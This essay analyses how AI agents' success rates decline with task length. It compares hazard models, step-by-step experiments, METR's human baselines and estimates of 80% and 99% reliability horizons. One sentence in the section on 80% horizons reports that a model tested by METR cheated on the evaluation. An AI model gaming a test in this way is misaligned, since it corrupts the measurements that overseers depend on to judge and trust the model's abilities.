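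Or the two-hour task may be harder from the start. The agent could have an 81% chance of getting through each hour, with a constant hazard throughout. This would happen if tasks that take people longer also tend to need more specialised knowledge or harder judgements, so that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Only the prefix assumption rules this out, and repeated runs at a single length can't test that assumption.

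The two explanations call for different ways of supervising an agent. If the risk rises during a task, the agent's last hour needs the closest checking, and restarting it with a clean context might help. If long tasks are harder throughout, checking only the end would miss many of the failures, and a restart wouldn't make the work easier. To tell which is right, Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several points and running each version repeatedly. Researchers could also insert errors to see whether an agent's mistakes make it more likely to fail later.

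## Experiments that lengthen one task and watch the error rate

METR's data include each task at only one length, so they can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task. A more direct test is to build a task out of many similar steps, lengthen it, and record the step at which each error happens. The late steps must be no harder in themselves than the early ones, because otherwise their difficulty could explain a rising error rate.

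If e₁ is the chance of an error at the first step, e₂ the chance at the second step given no error so far, and so on, an agent completes n steps without an error with probability

S(n) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

These error rates are the hazard, measured per step rather than per minute of human time. If the hazard is constant, accuracy per step stays level and the logarithm of S(n) falls in a straight line. The line bends downwards if the hazard rises and flattens if it falls. The table shows three agents that each complete 100 steps half the time, with Weibull shape parameters of 1, 2 and 0.5.

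| Hazard | Error rate at step 10 | Error rate at step 200 | Completes 25 steps | Completes 100 steps | Completes 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.7% | 0.7% | 84% | 50% | 25% |
| Rising | 0.1% | 2.7% | 96% | 50% | 6% |
| Falling | 1.1% | 0.2% | 71% | 50% | 38% |

Success falls with length whether the hazard is rising, constant or falling, so a drop in success alone doesn't show which is happening. Differences between runs, like differences between tasks, can make the hazard seem to fall, so a measured rise in hazard is more convincing than a measured fall.

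### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and every turn involves the same kind of work.

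They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant hazard, its accuracy would have been about 95.5% or less on every turn, including the first. In the experiment, accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

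Accuracy may fall because models find a long conversation harder to use, whatever it contains, or because their own earlier mistakes influence them. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn. It fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) had found something similar in a memory test. Gemma 2 27B had to compare each item with the one two places back, but drifted towards comparing it with the one just before, and drifted further as such answers built up in its history.

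Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained planted errors.

These two effects affect the success curve differently. The hazard is the chance of a first failure, so it depends only on runs whose history is still correct. In this task, a single wrong total makes the run a failure, so self-conditioning can only add errors to runs that have already failed. It lowers the average accuracy per turn but not the share of error-free runs. A rising hazard would appear as a decline in accuracy even when the history is correct, and the largest models showed almost no such decline over 100 turns. Self-conditioning would matter more on tasks that an agent can still complete after a first mistake, because that mistake makes one that ends the run more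 likely.

Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result instead of continuing a pattern. The setup also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck earlier totals gave mixed results.

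Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not do more than six. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's hazard were constant, this would mean about one error in 10,000 additions. But the test measured only the longest sum each model could do with 80% accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the hazard was constant.

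Sinha and colleagues also fixed the total number of additions and varied how many came in each turn, and success rates changed. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with medium-sized turns. This conflicts with Ord's second derivation of the exponential, which requires success to depend only on the total amount of work.

### Longer answers to the same kind of problem

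Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, used problems that a model answers in one go. The model replaces each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adds two long numbers, or multiplies two strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics with a short multiplication table. An answer counts as correct only if every position is right. They tested Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash without tools, usually on 100 problems of each length.

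This produced 19 success curves for different pairs of model and task, and all of them fell more sharply than an exponential. The models were nearly perfect on short problems, but their success rates dropped steeply as the problems got longer. The length at which success fell to 50% ranged from 7 letters for Gemini 2.5 Flash on one letter task to 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition. The Weibull fitted best on 14 of the 19 curves, though three other formulas fitted nearly as well.

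The sharpness of the collapse roughly indicates the Weibull shape parameter, κ. Hou and colleagues took the difference between the lengths at which a model succeeds 80% and 20% of the time, and divided it by the length at which it succeeds half the time. This ratio is 2 for an exponential curve. Their curves gave ratios from 0.61 to 1.55, which correspond to κ from about 3.2 down to 1.25. Hamilton's estimates of κ from METR's tasks were all below 1.

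The difference probably arises because METR's tasks vary widely in difficulty at any given length, which flattens the curve, while two random strings of 50 letters are about equally hard. Mixed difficulty can't explain Hou and colleagues' results, because a mix of constant hazards never gives a curve steeper than an exponential if the mix is the same at every length. Their curves are therefore good evidence that the average risk per position grows with the length of the problem.

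These experiments are weaker evidence that the risk grows as the model works through its answer. Hou and colleagues suggest that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but they scored only complete answers. A model sees the whole string before it writes the first letter, and may be less accurate at every position when the string is long. Therefore, even in these experiments, reading the curve as a record of when errors happen requires the prefix assumption. Scoring the same answers position by position would test that assumption.

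Hou and colleagues also had models multiply Pauli strings in parts, with a separate prompt for each part. Splitting the strings in two raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time from about 80 positions to 136. If the risk of error at each position were the same in short and long strings, splitting would have made no difference, because the chance of getting both halves right would equal the chance of getting the whole string right.

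### A ledger with three kinds of work

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record it had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

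On the first machine, the hazard for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% a step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, and the result on the second machine was almost the same. The running count had no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. The error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% a step on the first machine, though the uncertainty is large enough that it could have doubled. One task can therefore include some work with a rising hazard and some with a roughly constant hazard, and a single pass-or-fail score would hide the difference.

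Self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain the rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the hazard for duplicates still went up, although this check included only five late errors on each machine.

A better explanation is that the late steps were harder. Before step 200 on the first machine, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates from 5 or 40 records back. Afterwards it missed 4 of 100, so it didn't get worse at finding these. Many of the late errors involved duplicates from 150 or 300 records back, which can't occur early in the ledger. The model also reported new codes as duplicates once before step 200 and 39 times afterwards, when it had many more codes to confuse them with.

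It is hard to keep the difficulty of each step fixed when a task depends on memory. The same problem arises in real work such as programming, where an engineer has to fit each new part to everything already written. In such tasks, the hazard rises because the work itself gets harder as it builds up.

Other text in the conversation also affects the error rate. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the running count went wrong in all 20 runs on each machine, while copying and adding changed much less. In another test, Serval changed one of the model's earlier counts by 10, and the model carried the mistake forward in all 20 runs. Repeating the correct count before each record fixed the mistake within two steps. An agent that reads long files and program output might therefore have a higher hazard than one that takes the same number of steps with less to read.

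Larger models recognised duplicates more reliably. After step 173, the hazard per step was 1.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion one and 0.05% for the 32-billion one. The largest model also failed in a different pattern. Five of its 20 runs had an error of some kind within 25 steps, while six had none in all 400. If the hazard were constant and low enough for six runs to finish without an error, only one or two would be expected to have an error within 25 steps. This model's hazard may fall as a run continues, or some runs may start badly. The pattern doesn't pass Serval's strictest statistical test, and Serval calls for a replication.

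### When longer tasks are also different tasks

*Beyond pass@1*, by Khanal, Tao and Zhou, uses more realistic tasks but doesn't separate length from difficulty. It sorts 396 tasks into four groups by estimated human time: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Each agent attempts every task three times with each of two scaffolds. The longer groups contain different tasks, not extended versions of the short ones, so the repeated attempts don't isolate the effect of length.

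The effect of task length depends on the kind of work. From the shortest group to the longest, the average score for partly completed tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. If each tool call carries a similar risk, an hour of software work is riskier for an agent than an hour of document work.

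The paper's main argument for compounding errors also depends on the choice of length scale. The paper predicts a 33% success rate for Qwen3 30B on long tasks, assuming they are four times as long as short ones. In human time they are at least six times as long, so a constant hazard would predict at most 19%. The model's actual success rate of 22.2% is below the first prediction but above the second.

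The paper also reports that on longer tasks, a larger share of runs end before the agent completes the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, this share rose from 1% in the shortest group to 25% in the longest, and for DeepSeek V3 from 2% to 11%. The paper presents this as evidence that errors lead to further errors. But errors in earlier subtasks can't explain a failure on the first one. Long tasks may be harder from the start, or their first subtasks may be longer.

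### How far simple tasks can stand in for real ones

The strongest model in the three step-by-step experiments was GPT-5, released in August 2025. Newer models have much longer horizons on METR's tasks, so the step counts are out of date. The shape of the hazard may have changed too, since reasoning already removed self-conditioning in Qwen3. Serval's experiment is from October 2026, but it used the same model family as Sinha and colleagues and turned reasoning off.

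None of the three experiments let models use the tools an agent normally has. An agent with a command line could write a short program to add long numbers or spot duplicate codes, and the number of steps would then hardly matter. Its errors would more likely come from choosing the wrong method or misunderstanding the request, both of which these tasks were designed to exclude.

Steps also can't be converted directly into human minutes. A rising hazard per step produces a rising hazard per minute only if the number of steps in a minute of human work stays roughly constant. That may not hold in long projects, which may include routine work that a person does slowly and an agent does in one command.

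Real work also offers more chances to notice and repair mistakes. If a coding agent's tests fail or its program won't start, it can try again. Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed after one wrong total, even if the model later corrects it. They also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from more realistic benchmarks, and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. Those figures depend on judgement, and because they cover only failed runs, they don't show how often agents make similar mistakes and recover.

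The way a task is presented can affect whether agents solve it. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) describes an experiment that combined the instructions for every step of a command-line task into a single instruction. The environment and the work were unchanged, but agents no longer solved nine of the 25 tasks within the original turn limit.

### Nested versions of realistic tasks

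Zhao proposes testing a realistic task at several lengths. Researchers could do this by taking an eight-hour software project with a natural milestone at four hours and giving it to agents in three ways. Some agents would get only the first half, as a complete task. Others would get the whole project, and the researchers would check a copy of their work at the milestone without telling them the result. A third group would do only the second half, starting from a correct version of the half-finished project with no history of having worked on it.

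Suppose agents complete the first half of a project 80% of the time when that half is the whole task. If agents working on the full project complete that half correctly only 65% of the time, the prefix assumption is wrong, because the same work is harder for them when it is part of a longer task.

Suppose instead that they also reach the milestone 80% of the time, but only half of those that reach it complete the rest. If agents in the third group, which start the second half fresh, complete it 80% of the time, the others were probably held back by their own history, such as a cluttered context or unnoticed flaws in their earlier work. If the third group succeeds only 50% of the time, the second half is harder than the first. This comparison is the realistic equivalent of replacing a model's earlier answers with correct ones in the running-total task.

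Such experiments would be harder to run than the simple ones. Agents don't always work in the same order as people, so some may have nothing complete to check at the milestone. An agent may also have gone on to repair a mistake found there, so the researchers would need to let the run continue and compare the check with the final result. They would also have to time people on each half to make sure that both take the same amount of human time.

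They would also need many long tasks. Reliably distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 70% one takes roughly 300 independent attempts at each half. At METR's usual six runs per task, that means at least 50 tasks, and more if runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer.

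## Whether people's failure rates fall faster than models' do

People also succeed less often on longer tasks. In the attempts METR used to set its human times, success was about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks and still above 20% at 12 hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* suggested that this slow decline may distinguish people from AI agents, possibly because people are better at correcting earlier failures. If so, a person would do better on long projects than an agent with the same 50% horizon. But METR designed the attempts to measure how long tasks take, and the conditions people worked under affected how often they failed.

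### How METR paid, timed and scored people

METR recruited experienced professionals, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST tasks they worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for completing it and for finishing faster than others.

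Giving up counted as a failure, as did submitting a wrong answer. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme caused many of the failures, because someone who was stuck could often earn more by making a quick guess or quitting and starting another task. Other people lacked the expertise a task required. One might expect people paid for up to eight hours to have a horizon of about eight hours, so Kwa and colleagues consider the measured 1.5 hours artificially low. They also warn against comparing it directly with an AI model's horizon.

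It isn't clear how many attempts failed. The paper reports 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, but elsewhere it reports the same 286 successes in about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks alone. The failure rate is 49% by the first count and 38% by the second.

METR's own employees did the shortest tasks, called SWAA, under different conditions. A web app started timing them after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they answered. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%), not counting tasks that METR had already dropped because more than one person failed them.

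METR told people working on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems to get the best score they could in a fixed time, and allowed them to use AI tools. The passing threshold was these people's own average score, so roughly half of them would pass however hard the problem was. METR's fitted human curve gives a success rate of about 30% at eight hours, so including the RE-Bench attempts would tend to raise the curve for long tasks.

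### How the claim changed

In 2025, Ord compared the human results with a constant-hazard model with a half-life of 1.5 hours. His paper gives the model's predicted success rates as 25% at 3 hours, 12.5% at 6 hours and 6.25% at 12 hours. The last two figures are wrong because, under a constant hazard, doubling the task length squares the success rate rather than halving it. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the predicted success rate should be 0.4%.

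| Task length | Ord's printed figures | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 hours | 25% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 6 hours | 12.5% | 6.25% | 20% | 31% |
| 12 hours | 6.25% | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The error made the human results look closer to a constant hazard than they are. A success rate above 20% at 12 hours is more than 50 times what a constant hazard predicts, rather than three or four times.

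At that point, Ord thought that a constant hazard described agents reasonably well, whereas the hazard for people fell. In January 2026, Hamilton fitted Weibull curves and found a κ of about 0.37 for people and higher values, still below 1, for AI models. The hazard calculated from these curves therefore fell for agents too, but more slowly than for people. Ord accepted this and concluded that there still seems to be an important gap between people and agents.

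For a given horizon, a lower κ raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon but lowers it on shorter ones. For example, if a person with a κ of 0.37 and an agent with a κ of 0.6 both have a 4-hour horizon, the person completes 14% of 64-hour tasks and the agent 3%. On 15-minute tasks, the person succeeds 78% of the time and the agent 88%.

When Hamilton repeated the analysis on METR's new suite, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same scale parameter as people, but their κ was still higher. In the standard Weibull formula, the scale is the task length at which success falls to 37%. Curves with the same scale but different κ cross at that length, so these models would do better than people on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

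Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5's κ wasn't closer to the human value, but METR's fit on the old suite had given Opus 4.5 nearly the same slope as people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports slopes that convert to a β of 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and 0.55 for people, or κ values of roughly 0.42 and 0.40.

The human figure is close to Hamilton's 0.37, so the disagreement is about the model. Zhao's fits for four leading models, including Opus 4.5, gave slopes of at least 0.89 on the same older suite. METR's fitting program was still applying the penalty that made curves too flat, which explains at least some of the difference. The human-like slope may also be partly noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that one slope for all models generally predicts unseen results better than separate slopes, so an unusual slope for one model is weak evidence that it fails differently from the others.

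### Why the human curve might be flatter

Hamilton suggests that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. People will also fail less often if they repair more of their mistakes. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* showed with its three-state model that repairing errors at a steady rate lowers the hazard without making it fall over time. To produce a lower κ, people would have to get better at avoiding or repairing mistakes as they learned the task.

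Comparing older and newer AI models also gives evidence against repair as the main explanation. Newer models are better at changing course after a mistake, so they should have a lower κ if better repair were enough to flatten the curve. But κ has shown no clear trend as models have improved.

Researchers could test this explanation directly with METR's recordings by noting when each mistake happened and whether the person fixed it, then doing the same with agents' transcripts. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings to see how people spent their time, and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of it reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends recording correct answers that self-correction spoils as well as errors that it repairs. If repair explains the difference,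 the share of mistakes that get fixed should grow during a task for people but not for agents.

Ord's 2025 paper also offered a statistical explanation. Each agent has its own curve, but the human curve combines people of different ability. The group's hazard can fall even if each person's is constant, just as it can for a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

The differences between people would have to be large to explain the whole gap. Suppose each person's curve has a κ of 0.6, like an agent's, and a third of people have a horizon of 9 minutes, a third 90 minutes and a third 15 hours. Together they would complete 47% of 90-minute tasks and 21% of 12-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through their combined results at 10 minutes and 12 hours has a κ of about 0.40, which is close to the human figure, but in this example the best third have a horizon 100 times as long as the worst third. That spread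 seems too wide to come from general ability among experienced professionals, but it is more plausible if some of them worked on tasks outside their field.

If pooling is the cause, separate curves for individual people should be steeper than the combined one. Combining several agents with different horizons into one curve should also lower their κ, which researchers could check with existing data. Success would also fall more slowly with length than it would for any one person if METR gave the longest tasks to its strongest people, as ErnestScribbler suggested it might have. Assigning tasks at random within each field would remove this effect.

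Early quitting could make the human curve either flatter or steeper. If people abandon the same share of tasks at every length, the hazard appears to fall, because the risk of quitting doesn't grow with the task. But the pay scheme gave people more reason to abandon long tasks, since they could do several short ones in the same time, and that would make the curve steeper. The eight-hour limit on pay would have the same effect, because someone who needed 12 hours would work the last four unpaid. These pay conditions therefore explain the short human horizon better than they explain the slow decline beyond it.

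METR recorded how long people's attempts lasted, so its human data can show when people stopped working. Its pass-or-fail results for agents don't include this timing. If quitting causes many of people's failures, many failed attempts should end long before the task's usual completion time and without a serious answer. Paying a second group by the hour, with a bonus only for success, would show how much people's success curve depends on incentives.

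The way METR calculates task lengths could also flatten the human curve, because it uses only the times of people who succeed. Suppose a task would take most people eight hours, but one person finishes in three and three others give up. METR would record it as a three-hour task with a human success rate of 25%. The effect should be largest for long tasks, since Kwa and colleagues report that more than half of people often fail them.

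The human curve may also be distorted in a simpler way. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task. A task with a measured time must have at least one success, so with four attempts its observed human success rate can't be below 25%. If people had a 5% chance of success on a certain kind of long task, about four in five such tasks would have no successes, and the rest would show an average success rate of 27%. A human curve based only on tasks with measured times would therefore level off at the long end even if people's true success rate kept falling.

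The size of this distortion depends on whether the human curve includes tasks that nobody completed, using estimated lengths. Agents' results aren't distorted in the same way, because their successes aren't used to set task lengths. This is the first explanation to check, because it could produce a human success rate above 20% at 12 hours even if people and agents work in the same way. Researchers could remove the distortion by timing each task with one group of people and measuring success with another, counting even the tasks that nobody in the second group completed.

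New human data would take a lot of work to collect. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, gathering the existing, incomplete human results for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years.

### Where people overtake agents

If the human curve is flatter, an agent can have a longer 50% horizon than people and still do worse on long enough tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's log-logistic curves to calculate where the two cross. On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for people. The curves cross at about 4.5 hours, where both succeed about 36% of the time, and people do better on longer tasks.

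The two curves cross where the agent and people have equal odds of success. If the agent has horizon h and slope β, and people have horizon h_p and slope β_p, the crossing point is at

t = h · (h/h_p)^(β_p/(β − β_p))

For GPT-5, β is about 0.82 and β_p is about 0.55, so the exponent is about 2. GPT-5's horizon is 1.4 times the human horizon, so the curves cross at about 1.4² ≈ 2 times GPT-5's horizon.

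The exponent becomes very large when the slopes are nearly equal. In METR's original fit, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a slope close to the human one, which put the crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking this number seriously, because tiny errors in the slopes change it greatly and both success rates are close to zero at such lengths. Raising the model's slope from 0.58 to 0.61 would move the crossing point to less than 20 years. With the same horizon and the old suite's average slope of 0.87, the crossing point would be about 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks.

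Better human results would change the comparison even more. METR's human curve gives 22% success at 16 hours. The post considers a hypothetical stronger group that matches METR's participants on one-minute tasks but succeeds 50% of the time at 16 hours. Opus 4.5 then does better than people only on tasks shorter than 36 minutes. The model's results are the same in both comparisons, so it could be ahead of people on every practical task or behind on most substantial ones, depending on how well METR measured people.

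The post proposes the crossing point as an alternative to METR's fixed 50% horizon. It finds that the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months before Opus 4.5, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. Much of this faster growth follows from the formula. With GPT-5's slope held fixed, the crossing point grows roughly as the cube of the agent's 50% horizon, so it would double about every 2.3 months even if models' curves kept the same shape.

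The post also projected that models would overtake METR's human results at every task length by September 2026, or by April 2027 if people could complete 80% of 16-hour tasks. It fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. According to the post, the statistical support for this curve depended heavily on which models were included.

Agents seem to have passed METR's human results throughout the range of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87, would complete about 31% of 30-hour tasks, while the human curve gives 17%. This comparison is rough because the human curve comes from the old task suite and the model's horizon from the new one, and because the humans were contractors who had reasons to quit.

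Extending the human curve further gives implausible results for ordinary work. According to the post, people would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks, though software teams regularly finish projects of that length. The post suggests that month-long tasks on METR's trend might be more like proving a difficult theorem than doing a month of routine programming. If so, the curve can't show whether people or agents would do better on an ordinary month-long project.

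## From the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon

An agent that fails half the time is useful only to someone who checks its work. If a shop lets an agent handle 1,000 refund requests a week without supervision, the agent will get 500 wrong at a 50% success rate, 200 at 80% and 10 at 99%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued in 2025 that real work often requires success rates of 95% or more, and that this was one reason agents with one-hour horizons had not taken over short jobs such as answering emails. METR publishes only 50% and 80% horizons, so anyone who wants a 99% horizon has to calculate it from a fitted curve, and the result depends heavily on which curve they choose.

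### Horizons at four success rates

The horizon for a success rate p is the length T_p at which the success curve equals p. Solving S(T_p) = p gives

Exponential: T_p = h · log2(1/p)

Weibull: T_p = h · (log2(1/p))^(1/κ)

Log-logistic: T_p = h · ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

For p = 0.99, log2(1/p) is 0.0145, so the exponential model's 99% horizon is 1.45% of its 50% horizon. The Weibull model's 99% horizon is a much smaller fraction, 0.0145 raised to the power 1/0.6. The table gives each horizon as a fraction of T50, followed by its value for an agent with a T50 of 4 hours.

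| Success rate | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 (1 hour 17 minutes) | 1/6.6 (36 minutes) | 1/5.3 (45 minutes) |
| 90% | 1/6.6 (36 minutes) | 1/23 (10 minutes) | 1/14 (17 minutes) |
| 99% | 1/69 (3.5 minutes) | 1/1,160 (12 seconds) | 1/254 (57 seconds) |
| 99.9% | 1/693 (21 seconds) | 1/54,000 (0.3 seconds) | 1/4,110 (3.5 seconds) |

Some copies of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* give both the 99% and the 99.9% horizon as 1/70 of the 50% horizon. The 99.9% figure should be about 1/700, since under a constant hazard each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about 10.

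Epoch AI similarly estimated from METR's curve that the 99% horizon is about a hundredth of the 50% horizon, or less than a minute for a model with a one-hour T50. This ratio follows from the log-logistic formula with a slope of 1. With the flatter slope in the table, the same model's 99% horizon would be 14 seconds.

### Predicted and measured 80% horizons

The 80% horizon is the only high-reliability figure METR reports, so it offers the nearest thing to a test. The next table compares METR's figures with what each curve predicts from the 50% horizon alone. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

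| Model and suite | 50% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, TH1.0 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min | 14 min | 17 min |
| GPT-5, TH1.0 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min | 26 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min | 44 min | 54 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 15 min |
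| Claude Mythos Preview, TH1.1 | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5 h 09 min | at least 2 h 25 min | at least 3 h 01 min |

For every model, the exponential predicts a longer 80% horizon than METR found. If Mythos Preview had a constant hazard, an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of only 9 hours 38 minutes. (Other accounts put its 80% horizon at about 4 hours, which would still imply a 50% horizon of less than 13 hours.) The other two curves work well for o3, GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, but they also predict much longer 80% horizons than METR found for the two Opus models.

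METR calculates its 80% horizons from a log-logistic curve with a separate slope for each model, so an error in the slope changes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. For Opus 4.6, METR first published a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of almost 14. The fit had mistakenly penalized steep slopes, and removing that penalty lowered the ratio to about 10.

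Using one slope for all models lowers the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon much further. The figures in METR's analysis of its modelling choices imply that, with a shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes. This ratio of 5.2 corresponds to a β of about 0.84. The shared slope also predicts unseen tasks better, so the unusually wide gaps for the Opus models are probably mostly noise, and a ratio of about 5 is a better guess for a new model than 3 or 10.

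The 50% horizons of the strongest models are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that even she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. METR's later test of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't provide a newer ratio because the model cheated.

### Why the curves separate at 99%

The Weibull and log-logistic curves in the tables have the same 50% horizon and the same steepness there, but they approach 100% differently. When a task is much shorter than T50, the chance of failure is approximately

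Exponential: 0.69 · (t/h)

Weibull: 0.69 · (t/h)^0.6

Log-logistic: (t/h)^0.83

To make failures ten times rarer, tasks must be 10 times shorter under the exponential model, 16 times shorter under the log-logistic and 46 times shorter under the Weibull. A small disagreement between the models at 80% success therefore grows with each tenfold reduction in the failure rate.

This disagreement is hard to detect in the data. For an agent with a 4-hour horizon, the Weibull and log-logistic models predict failure rates of 12% and 9% on 15-minute tasks, 2.5% and 1.0% on one-minute tasks, and 0.9% and 0.2% on ten-second tasks. As tasks get shorter, the difference shrinks from 3 percentage points to less than 1, which makes it harder to detect, but the ratio of the failure rates, which the 99% horizon depends on, grows from about 1.3 to nearly 4.

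Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's, while in the table above it is a little more than a fifth. Both can be right, because the ratio depends on the fitted parameters. If the two curves have the same 50% horizon and the same steepness at that point, the log-logistic's 99% horizon is about e^(0.92/κ) times the Weibull's. This ratio is 2.8 when κ is 0.9 and 4.6 when κ is 0.6, and it reaches 20 only when κ is as low as 0.31.

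Curves fitted to real results don't have to match in this way, because each is fitted to all of a model's results, and the two can differ in steepness and even in T50. With a κ of 0.6 and the same T50, the gap reaches 20-fold if β is 1.13 instead of 0.83. Even a fivefold gap justifies Ord's description of 99% horizons as "deeply uncertain". For example, a 57-second task might be a short edit to a file, while a 12-second one is closer to choosing the right file to open.

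### Failures that shorter tasks don't prevent

All three formulas assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. But if an agent fails a small share of tasks regardless of length, its success rate has a ceiling below 100%, even on the shortest tasks.

METR tried a 99.5% ceiling on success, which means an agent fails at least one task in 200. It based the figure loosely on research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. For the agent with a 4-hour T50, this ceiling would cut the 99% horizon from 57 seconds to 25 on the log-logistic curve, from 12 seconds to 4 on the Weibull, and from 3.5 minutes to 1.7 on the exponential. None of the curves would still have a 99.9% horizon, and with a 99% ceiling they would lose the 99% horizon too.

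Such a small ceiling hardly affects the horizons that METR reports. For Opus 4.6, it raises the 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to about 1 hour 17 minutes. METR found that the curve with the ceiling predicted unseen tasks about as well as the curve without it, so we can't tell from METR's results whether a 99.9% horizon exists or how long it would be.

Faulty tests could also produce a measured ceiling. If one task in 100 has a scoring program that rejects correct answers, even a perfectly reliable agent can't score above 99%. METR says it doesn't report 99% horizons partly because broken tasks would affect them much more than they affect 50% horizons. It would also need many more tasks, most of them very short, and it finds it hard to design such tasks and time people on them reliably.

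Confirming a 99% success rate at one task length takes about 300 different tasks with no failures, because an agent with a lower true rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. Confirming 99.9% takes about 3,000 tasks, also with no failures. TH1.1 has only 66 tasks in its collection of single steps that take a few seconds.

Telling the Weibull from the log-logistic is harder. For the agent with a 4-hour horizon, the Weibull gives a failure rate of 2.5% on one-minute tasks and the log-logistic gives 1.0%. Researchers would need roughly 500 to 700 of these tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if the log-logistic has a 99.5% ceiling, the failure rates on ten-second tasks are almost the same, at 0.9% for the Weibull and 0.7% for the log-logistic. Researchers would then have to test several lengths, including tasks of about one second, where the Weibull's failure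 rate is 0.2% and the log-logistic's is 0.5%. Detecting that last difference takes more than 2,000 tasks, so a decisive test would need several thousand in all.

Running a few hundred tasks many times each would not be an adequate substitute, because repeated runs of the same task usually agree.

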